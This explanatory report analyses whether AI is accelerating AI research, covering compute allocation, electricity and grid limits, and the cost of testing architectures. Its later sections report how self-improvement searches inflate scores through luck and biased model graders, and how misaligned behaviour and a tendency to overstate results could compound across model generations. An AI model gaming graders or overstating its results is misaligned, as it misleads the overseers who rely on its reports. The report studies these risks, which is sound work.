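The second condition makes the argument over compute matter in practice. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought progress to 1.8 times the earlier pace, compared with 1.44 times if AI caused 44% of it.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra estimated how large a gain in research labour could have doubled overall progress. The gain is much more than twofold, because progress also depends on things other than labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

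Models improve because developers find better algorithms and because they use more training compute. Let *s* be the share of the old pace that came from training compute, and suppose that this part has not sped up. For the total to double, algorithms must improve *m* times as fast, where

2 = (1 − s) × m + s

*m* is 2.5 if *s* is a third and 3 if *s* is a half. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

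Progress on algorithms depends on labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that research compute has grown no faster than before. Progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

That would be enough to start the acceleration, but sustaining it takes more, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster. Suppose that labour and research compute each used to double every year, and that this was just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. To sustain twice that rate, research effort has to grow fourfold each year. If compute still only doubles, labour has to grow eightfold. The human staff doubles as before, so the boost from AI has to become four times as large every year. Cotra reasons in the same way, though without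 these numbers, that after several months of faster progress the necessary gain has risen to perhaps tenfold.

Tenfold here means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, as if everyone could think, read, type and hold meetings ten times faster. A staff ten times as large would get much less done, because people would duplicate each other's work.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls on the company's chat system, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), also at METR, made a firmer but lower estimate, starting from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code. If the code is as good as before and no wordier, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone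 have more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

Cotra's result depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with compute. Greenblatt's best guess is a weight of 0.55 on labour, but Redwood Research also treats 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. Before allowing for harder discoveries, the labour gain that would double overall progress is:

| Weight on labour | If algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast | If they must improve 3 times as fast |
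|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |

Anthropic's 40-fold figure from April matches the most demanding case in this table. If that figure were right, even a real 12-fold gain could not have doubled progress on its own.

### Whether research compute grew too

The calculation also assumes that Anthropic left its plans for research compute unchanged when its researchers became several times more productive. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that no sensible company would do that.

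Suppose AI lets the researchers do five times as much work, and progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, the formula Tadepalli takes from Greenblatt. With the same chips, progress becomes 2.4 times as fast. An extra chip also becomes 2.4 times as valuable to the company, because there are more good ideas to test on it. If chips still cost the same, the company should keep adding them until the next one is worth no more than its price, which happens when research compute has also grown fivefold. Progress is then five times as fast, with a factor of 2.4 from labour and 2.1 from compute.

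Because the two factors multiply, their shares must be compared on a logarithmic scale, where labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. By Barlark's account of the argument, AI's share falls to 44%, 36% is attributed to research compute, and 20% remains unexplained.

Cotra's estimate would also be lower if research compute grew in step with labour. A 2.5-fold gain in each would then make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, without anyone having to work at ten times the old speed.

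Remarks by Anthropic's staff suggest that they ran more experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that the only limits were "ideas & compute". More experiments usually require more chips, although researchers can save some chips by running smaller experiments.

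Tadepalli's argument is weakest where it assumes that the price of compute stays the same however much a company wants. To get more research compute, Anthropic has to buy or rent chips in a tight market, or take them away from training and from paying customers. Suppose that the cost of the next chip rises in proportion to compute^e. The company then stops adding chips sooner, and AI's share of the combined gain from labour and compute becomes

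(0.55 + e) / (1 + e)

With labour five times as productive, this gives:

| Rise in the cost of the next chip when research compute doubles | Growth in research compute | AI's share of the combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 times | 55% |
| 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 72% |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 78% |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 81% |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 85% |

Tadepalli likewise finds that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises by a factor of about 2.5 with every doubling. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold, because researchers with too few chips get little done.

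Anthropic could plausibly face costs that steep. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the company's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, while its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold. Each chip therefore seems to earn much more from customers than it used to, so moving one to research means giving up more income. But the extra income also lets the company buy more chips, and no public figure shows which effect is larger.

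AI's share would also be higher if Anthropic had been slow to adjust. It would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because frontier companies constantly argue over who gets compute.

A third way to justify METR's figure is to give labour a weight of about 0.9 in the formula, but the evidence on spending suggests a lower weight. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, and salaries make up about a third of development costs, labour's weight is about a third. By Tadepalli's method, AI would then account for about 27% of the acceleration.

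The disagreement may be partly about what counts as caused by AI. In the example with five times the labour, removing the extra chips would cut the speed-up from 5 to 2.4, while removing the AI would eliminate it, because the company would have had no reason to add chips without more ideas to test. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the additional compute for this reason. Crediting AI in this way is fair when describing what started the acceleration, but it is a poor way to predict what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

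Tadepalli has no direct evidence that research compute grew faster than before, and infers it from what a rational company would do. Steady growth, however fast, would not explain an acceleration, because it was already part of the earlier pace. Anthropic has begun to release relevant figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, along with how much research AI does and how well people oversee it. A data series going back to 2024 that separated compute for experiments from compute for training runs and for serving customers would nearly settle the question.

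### A limit that moves with spending

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the episode rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute speeds up too. Davidson assumes that only labour has sped up. The conclusion holds if research compute stayed on its old path. But if Tadepalli is right, both inputs sped up together, and progress would have doubled even if labour could not replace compute at all (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of zero).

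Even on Davidson's reading, compute could become a bottleneck later. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" and notes that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, so progress might slow if training runs stopped growing. The speed-up so far is too small to test how research would go with a hundred or a thousand times the labour.

On either account, compute was not a fixed limit on Anthropic's research, because the company kept getting more of it. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much went to research, but they do show how quickly the limit can change.

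Better models help to raise the compute limit because they bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Borrowing and outside investment can pay for more chips than revenue alone. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that a lack of money is unlikely to be the first thing that stops frontier companies from adding compute.

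More compute also makes a faster pace easier to sustain. In the example where discoveries get harder, labour had to grow eightfold a year because compute only doubled. If compute grew fourfold, labour would need to grow only fourfold, and the boost from AI would have to double each year instead of quadrupling. Tadepalli concludes from this dependence that regulatory limits on research compute would slow AI development more than METR's 80% figure implies.

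A company can expand this quickly only while it uses a small part of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. They could therefore still grow faster than the total supply, but not for long. If a company starts with 10% and quadruples its compute every year while the world's supply doubles, it will have 20% after one year, 40% after two and 80% after three. After that, it can grow hardly any faster than the world's supply.

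## How electricity limits the number of experiments

Every chip that a company adds for research also needs electricity, and new power lines take longer to build than data centres do. The computing a site can do depends on its power supply and the efficiency of its chips:

FLOP per second = power × FLOP per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so the formula multiplies the energy supplied each second by the computing done per joule. To run more trials at once, a developer needs more power or chips that do more computing per joule.

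### The energy used by one trial

The example trial from earlier trains a 7-billion-parameter model with 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, on chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling, it performs about 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. The trial then uses 2.1 × 10¹⁰ joules, or 5.7 megawatt-hours, a little over half of what a typical American home uses in a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same calculation gives:

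| Training run | FLOP | Electricity | Cost of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 kWh | $0.09 |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 117 kWh | $9 |
| 7 billion parameters | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 5.7 MWh | $460 |
| 70 billion parameters | 5.9 × 10²³ | 570 MWh | $46,000 |
| A very large run | 10²⁷ | 970 GWh | $78 million |

In every row, electricity makes up between 5% and 6% of the cost of renting the chips at $2 an hour. If the price of electricity tripled and the chips' owner passed on the whole increase, the 7-billion-parameter trial would cost about $9,100 instead of $8,200, and few developers would cancel an experiment over that difference.

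A shortage of power matters much more than its price, because chips earn nothing without electricity. A site with the computing power of 1.1 million of these chips and a total demand of 1.3 gigawatts loses about $1.6 billion of chip time, at the same rent, for each month it waits for power. Paying triple for electricity would add about $155 million a month, so five years of triple prices would cost roughly as much as a six-month delay. Developers therefore accept expensive power if it comes soon.

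### How many trials one large site can run

Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, is about that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its IT power, the power its computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling, at 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre by IT power in September, but by 6 November a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic had passed it, with 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI infers many of its figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and about a fifth of its estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the true order could be different.

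At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 946 megawatts would power about 676,000 chips. Those chips could run about 4,000 of the 7-billion-parameter trials a day, or complete one run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks.

That calculation is out of date. The site uses Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that together they match 1.112 million H100s, the older Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick. This works out at 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. If each equivalent still delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the results change as follows:

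| | At 1.4 kW per chip | With the site's actual chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 676,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Useful FLOP per second | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 7-billion-parameter trials per day | 4,000 | 6,500 |
| Days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 43 | 26 |

Part of this improvement comes from a difference in accounting, because the 1.4-kilowatt figure includes cooling and the 946-megawatt figure does not. Epoch AI usually adds 20% to 40% to IT power for cooling and other losses. On that basis, the older chips needed 1.0 to 1.2 kilowatts of IT power each, and the newer ones do about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much computing per joule. If a developer also trained with less precise 8-bit numbers and reached 40% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, the site could run about 13,000 trials a day.

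No research team needs 6,500 small trials a day, so electricity hardly limits experiments of that size, but it does limit large ones. The same site could run 65 trials a day with 70 billion parameters, or 14 runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Each 10²⁷ FLOP run would use as much electricity as 170,000 of the 7-billion-parameter trials. Researchers will run short of these large experiments if they have to test ideas near the frontier, as some of the evidence on substitution suggests. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor also share Colossus 2, and part of the work at any such site is serving customers, which leaves less electricity for experiments.

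Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but individual projects can still fall behind. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but in November its IT power was still at the June level, and Epoch AI now expects the next expansion in early 2027. The largest site it tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2,260 megawatts when it is complete in 2028.

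### Why new power takes years

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, twice as much as now, according to its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* (summarised in Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That would still be only about 3% of the world's electricity, but much of the demand arrives in a few places at once, which makes it harder to supply. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the IEA counted 93 large AI sites under construction that will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the local system's current peak demand if developers built them all (Eastmoney, 2026, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*).

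A developer applies to the grid operator for a connection. The operator's engineers model how the grid would handle the new load on a hot afternoon or just after a power station failed. If the existing equipment could not carry the load, someone has to build a new line or a new substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. That work needs permits from every authority along the route, and landowners and residents may object. Other applicants are waiting for the same engineers and equipment.

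O'Sullivan reports that a data centre takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or a substation takes roughly twice as long. currentclimatedp, in *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's work, gives the waits for equipment. Together with the usual wait for a connection, they are:

| What the site needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| High-end memory for AI chips | 1–2 years |
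| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| The data centre itself | 2–3 years |
| A high-voltage line or substation | 4–6 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| A grid connection, where queues are long | 5–10 years |

A determined developer can build much faster than the table implies. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. It had about 240 megawatts of computing hardware running by October and 946 megawatts by June 2026. Those sixteen months would have been too short to add a new transmission line.

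Manufacturers could shorten the waits for equipment by building more factories, but currentclimatedp expects only modest expansion because they are wary of adding capacity they may not need later. Their caution is reasonable. In Texas, requests to connect large loads, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Many of those projects will never be built, because developers often apply in several places and build in one, but grid engineers still have to study the applications.

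More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and data centres, are stuck in queues for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thinks better equipment on existing lines and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect in the near term. Under a flexible connection, a data centre gets power sooner but agrees to cut its use when the grid is under strain. This arrangement suits research better than serving customers, since a program can save a partly trained model, pause for two hours and carry on. If the grid needed such cuts for 1% of the year, the developer would lose about 1% of its computing.

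Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, considers grids a tighter limit than chips, but IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also describes a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which every advanced AI chip needs, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Analysts estimate that memory factories can support about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year until then. O'Sullivan puts expected growth in data-centre capacity at 120 gigawatts by the end of the decade, or about 24 a year. The two limits are so close that if one were relieved, the other would soon hold back growth.

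### Generating power on site and linking sites

Many developers now plan to generate their own electricity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 proposed campuses of over 100 megawatts and finds that developers plan to run the largest, which would need several gigawatts each, entirely off the grid. For Colossus 2, SpaceXAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have chosen that location to get approval faster.

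A site that generates its own power with gas turbines also needs batteries and spare generators. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange results, and the IEA notes that a site's demand can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. Turbines can't respond that fast, so batteries have to absorb the swings. The spare generators keep trials running while a turbine is being repaired. The agency calculates that reliable on-site gas power takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the demand it serves.

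Those turbines are already in short supply. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and a developer who faces a five-year wait for one gains little over waiting for the grid. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation, but currentclimatedp reports that only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. That would be between an eighth and a quarter of the expected growth in capacity, which would help a few companies a great deal but would not solve the general problem.

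Small experiments are easier to power when they are spread over several sites, because a company can put each site wherever the grid has spare capacity. The trials don't depend on each other while they run, so a company with ten 100-megawatt sites can test about as many small models as a company with one 1,000-megawatt site.

One large training run is harder to divide among sites, because they have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. If a model has a trillion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter, each exchange is two terabytes, which would take 1.6 seconds to send over a link that carries 10 terabits per second. If each training step processes 50 million tokens, two sites the size of Colossus 2 would finish the calculation in about a third of a second and spend most of their time waiting for the exchange. A link ten times as fast would cut the exchange to 0.16 seconds.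 Alternatively, each site can take many steps between exchanges, which reduces traffic but may make training less efficient. Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work on the same run over a dedicated optical network. The electricity available at one site therefore doesn't set an absolute limit on the size of a run, but spreading a run across sites takes money and engineering effort.

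### The United States and China

American developers have plenty of advanced chips but struggle to find enough power for them, while Chinese developers mostly have enough power but too few advanced chips. China has built power stations and transmission lines faster than any other country for decades, but American export controls restrict its access to Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

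Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among China's largest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts its computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, which it still ranks as the world's largest by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists about 112,000 Huawei Ascend chips at the site, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, on 170 megawatts. At the same efficiency in use, Horinger could run about 480 of the example trials a day.

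Horinger uses 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, about two and a half times as much as Colossus 2, or closer to twice as much if Horinger's 170 megawatts includes cooling. To match Colossus 2 with the same mix of chips, Huawei would need about 2.3 gigawatts and 1.5 million chips. China could supply the electricity with one or two large coal plants, but 1.5 million chips is nearly fourteen times as many as Horinger has. Abundant power lets a developer use less efficient chips, but the developer still needs enough of them.

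The difference affects what each country would gain from more efficient hardware. An American developer with a fixed grid connection could run twice as many experiments on chips that did twice as much computation per joule. Unless the new chips were also faster or easier to make, a Chinese developer short of chips would mainly save on electricity, which is a small part of the cost.

The two countries also differ in how much carbon their power emits. According to Kitson, the IEA expects that by 2030 natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres, and coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China.

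### How close chips are to the physical floor

A developer who can't get more power can still get more computing from each joule, and physics sets a limit to that too. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one known value. That lowers the entropy of the memory, and since total entropy can't fall, the surroundings must take up at least as much in the form of heat. At room temperature, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

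The chips at Colossus 2 use about 2.1 × 10⁻¹² joules per useful FLOP, around 700 million times the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit. That comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because one multiplication passes through thousands of logic gates and most of them discard information. If a FLOP erases 5,000 bits, today's chips use roughly 150,000 times the minimum.

Ordinary silicon chips can't get near that minimum. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, which uses energy in proportion to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would cut the energy to a quarter. But a transistor at a low voltage never switches fully off, and its leakage current rises about tenfold each time designers lower its switching threshold by 60 millivolts. Random heat motion also flips weak signals, so a reliable bit needs dozens of times the energy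 k × T. The wires between gates also add far more capacitance than the gates themselves.

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took these effects into account in 2023 and estimated that silicon chips could eventually become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. The estimate depends on how small future transistors get and how much current they leak, and chipmakers have already achieved a little of the gain. If efficiency doubled every two years, a 200-fold gain would take about 15 years. With the full gain, a site with the power of Colossus 2 could run more than a million of the example trials a day. The physical limit on efficiency is therefore no obstacle to self-improvement in the next few years, when slow growth in power supply and slow improvement in chips matter much more.

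Much of the energy in a chip goes into moving numbers rather than calculating with them. In a widely used 2014 comparison, the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz reported that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in chips of that period took about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one from main memory took at least 640. Memory has since moved closer to the processor, and the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips uses roughly 4 picojoules per bit. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 64 picojoules, some 30 times Colossus 2's total energy budget per FLOP.

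Chips stay within that budget by using each number many times each time they fetch it. If a program divides large matrices into square tiles 128 numbers wide, it performs about 128 FLOP for each number fetched. The energy used for fetching then falls to 0.5 picojoules per FLOP, about a quarter of the total. Tiles twice as wide would halve that energy, but only if they fit in the chip's fast memory. The tile sizes that AlphaEvolve tuned for Google can therefore affect energy use as well as speed.

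Running AI agents requires more memory access per FLOP than training does. A language model writing text for a single user must fetch every weight for every token, and it performs only two FLOP with each. Fetching a weight takes 64 picojoules, which works out to 32 picojoules per FLOP, about 15 times the energy of training. Serving 100 requests together spreads each fetch over 200 FLOP and reduces the energy to 0.3 picojoules per FLOP. A company that replaces human researchers with agents can therefore limit the energy each agent uses by running many copies at once, but one very fast agent working alone doesn't get this saving.

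### From slower computing to delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much AI progress would slow if power shortages slowed the growth of computing. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

In their model the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use research compute E:

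Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The second line is Whitfill and Wu's equation with research compute as the only input and φ written as 1 − β, so λ/β is the return to research. If training and research compute grow together, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The growth rates in this formula are logarithmic, so a change from fourfold to twofold growth per year counts as a halving. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Compute does double damage in this model, because a slowdown means both smaller training runs and fewer experiments to find better algorithms.

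Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at 0.454, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. If compute grows fourfold a year, these estimates imply that the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR observed from 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles each year, the time horizon would double every 13.6 months.

To check that γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method stays nearly the same. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within each family, and 95% after they corrected for models that had too little training data for their size. The line seemed to flatten for the largest models. They call the evidence limited because it comes from two families and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

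They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown would delay an AI system that can do month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and one that can do them 80% of the time by seven years. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If γ also falls as models grow, the delays lengthen, and a system that can do week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

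Those dates are now outdated. By November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. At that pace, they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027, well before the date forecast even without a slowdown.

The faster pace also casts doubt on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that experiments are the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a software-only explosion from the start. When they added human staff as an input, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, but they assumed that staff would keep growing by 60% a year, and AI labour can grow much faster. If AI labour caused the recent acceleration, slower compute growth would now hold back progress less than the formula implies. But Tadepalli argues that research compute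 caused much of the acceleration, in which case the formula may still be roughly right.

On the second reading, a rough calculation shows that an electricity shortage could slow progress to a little over half its previous rate. If chips do 1.4 times as much computing per joule each year, developers need 2.9 times as much power every year to make compute grow fourfold. If grid delays limit power growth to 1.5 times a year, compute grows only 2.1-fold, and the time horizon would double every 6.7 months instead of 3.6. AI would be able to do month-long tasks about eight months later than on the current trend, and year-long tasks (2,000 working hours) about nineteen months later.

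## How poor understanding of neural networks slows improvement

More chips and electricity let a developer run more trials, but they don't reduce the number of trials needed to test an idea. That number is high because nobody can calculate from a network's design how well it will perform, so developers have to use compute to train it and find out. Nobody can reliably tell from a trained network's weights why it does well or whether it has a hidden fault, either, so a careful developer checks each result before building on it, which mostly takes people's time.

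### Why a design has to be trained to be judged

Researchers cannot calculate how well a neural network will perform from its design alone, the way an engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear before it is built. Even a scaling law can predict a large model's loss only after researchers have trained smaller models of the same design.

Partial theories already let researchers skip some trials, as muP does in the search for a learning rate. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar shortcut for choosing architectures, starting from what researchers had learned by studying how networks work internally.

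That earlier research had found that Transformers learn to look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" once, this mechanism makes "Okafor" a likely continuation the next time "Mrs" appears. In 2023 Simran Arora and colleagues at Stanford studied several architectures that avoid attention, the Transformer's method of comparing each token with earlier ones. They found that weakness at this kind of recall explained 82% of the gap in language modelling between those architectures and Transformers. A direct test of recall might therefore reveal a poor architecture without a long training run.

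Poli and colleagues used six small tasks with made-up tokens:

| Task | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| Recall | Read pairs such as A–4 and B–7, then give 7 when B returns |
| Fuzzy recall | Do the same when each half of a pair may span several tokens |
| Noisy recall | Do the same with irrelevant tokens mixed in |
| Selective copying | Copy certain tokens in order and skip the rest |
| Compression | Pack a random sequence into one token's signals so that a later layer can rebuild it |
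| Memorisation | Learn a fixed list of pairs during training |

They tested 21 architectures, each with only two blocks of layers, and each training run took minutes. They varied the difficulty by changing the length of the input, the number of different tokens and the amount of training data. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every architecture with a fixed-size memory the same amount of memory. They also tried several learning rates for each architecture and kept the best runs.

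Architectures built from a single kind of layer each did well on particular tasks. Mamba, an alternative to attention, did best at compression, while Hyena, another alternative, did best at fuzzy recall. Hybrids that alternated different kinds of layer were 8.1% more accurate on average than the rest.

The team then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to test whether the small tasks predicted language model performance. Architectures that scored higher on the tasks generally had lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token that rises and falls with the loss. The best new designs had up to 20% lower perplexity than the strongest existing ones trained with the same compute. The best hybrids used attention in about a quarter of their layers.

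At the prices used earlier, training all 21 architectures at 7 billion parameters would cost about $172,000. Using the small tasks to choose three finalists and training only those would cost about $25,000, plus the cost of the short runs.

The prediction was most reliable within one family of designs. As Poli and colleagues improved Hyena step by step, each gain on the tasks came with a gain in language modelling, but comparisons between families were noisier. Scores on the memorisation task didn't predict language modelling performance, perhaps because all the architectures did about equally well on it. The ranking of the architectures changed when the team trained models on raw bytes instead of word fragments. Two-block networks also can't test designs whose advantage depends on connections across many layers.

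Later models show both the promise and the limits of this approach. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear both used full attention in one layer out of four, the proportion that Poli and colleagues had found best, although their other layers were of newer kinds. MiniMax returned to full attention for its M2 model. It said its earlier hybrid had matched full attention on standard benchmarks, but at larger scale was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning, which none of the six tasks tests. Developers who understand a network's internals can identify designs that lack a known mechanism, but they still need a large trial when nobody knows which mechanisms matter.

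### How a score can rise while the model stays the same

A search program keeps whatever scores best, and scores contain luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens when luck is all there is. Suppose a program scores its current model and then N changed versions, none of them any better, and accepts a version whenever its score beats the best so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, the i-th score has a 1/i chance of being the highest yet. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

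1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

The reported score climbs with each acceptance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the results are:

| Useless changes tried | Expected number accepted | Expected rise in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

If a model gets 80% of a 1,000-question test right, the standard deviation of its score is about 1.3 percentage points. Trying 99 useless changes and keeping the one that scores best would seem to gain about 3 points, but the expected gain on new questions would be zero.

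Real searches usually inflate scores less than this. All the candidates answer the same questions, so they share much of their luck, which doesn't favour one over another. Studies of ImageNet, a long-used image benchmark, and of Kaggle's machine-learning contests found less inflation than the theoretical worst case. Developers can also guard against inflation by keeping some questions out of the search entirely, or by accepting only gains too large to be due to chance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite live experiments in which a stricter acceptance rule cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero.

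Fresh questions don't help if the grader is biased. Suppose a language model grades the answers and prefers long ones. The search will then favour changes that lengthen answers, and a second grader with the same taste will approve. If each of ten accepted changes adds 0.2 points of undeserved score, and the second grader shares half of the bias, the final check will overstate the gain by

10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 point

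Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an experiment in which a model trained against its own judgement. The judge accepted more and more answers, but accuracy measured against a hidden answer key did not rise. Judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers. In a robotics experiment, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, yet the robot never completed the task they were meant to help with.

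Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how well researchers guard against these errors in 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 60% of the studies, the researchers tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose it. They ran the whole process at least twice and checked the results independently in only 22%. In a smaller random sample classified by people, the shares were lower, at 45% and 14%.

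The claim that matters most to an intelligence explosion, that a system has become better at making improvements, has the least evidence. A system may make larger gains in later rounds just because it has reached a model that is easier to improve. To rule this out, a researcher has to give the earlier and later versions of the system the same starting model and budget, then compare what they produce. Of 26 studies that reported a system getting better at making improvements, only four made that comparison.

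### Errors that pass to the next model

A change that only appears to improve a model does little harm until a developer adopts it and later experiments build on it. Today's models also write training data, grade answers and draft tests for their successors, so a fault in one model can reach the next in several ways.

Whether such faults become more common depends on how each model's fault rate compares with its predecessor's. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs contain a fault, and that each new model has *r* times its predecessor's rate. If *r* is 1.5, the rate reaches 7.6% after five generations. If *r* is 0.5, it falls to 0.03%. Checks reduce *r*, while training on unexamined output can raise it. Faults can also include misaligned behaviour, which goes against what a model's developers intend. Anthropic warns that this behaviour, rare in today's models, could compound as models build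 their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether r is above or below 1, and it probably differs between faults. A bug that crashes the training program won't last one generation because everyone notices it, but a slight tendency to overstate results could last several, since it makes a model's work look better to a grader who doesn't check the details.

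### Why human review becomes the slow step

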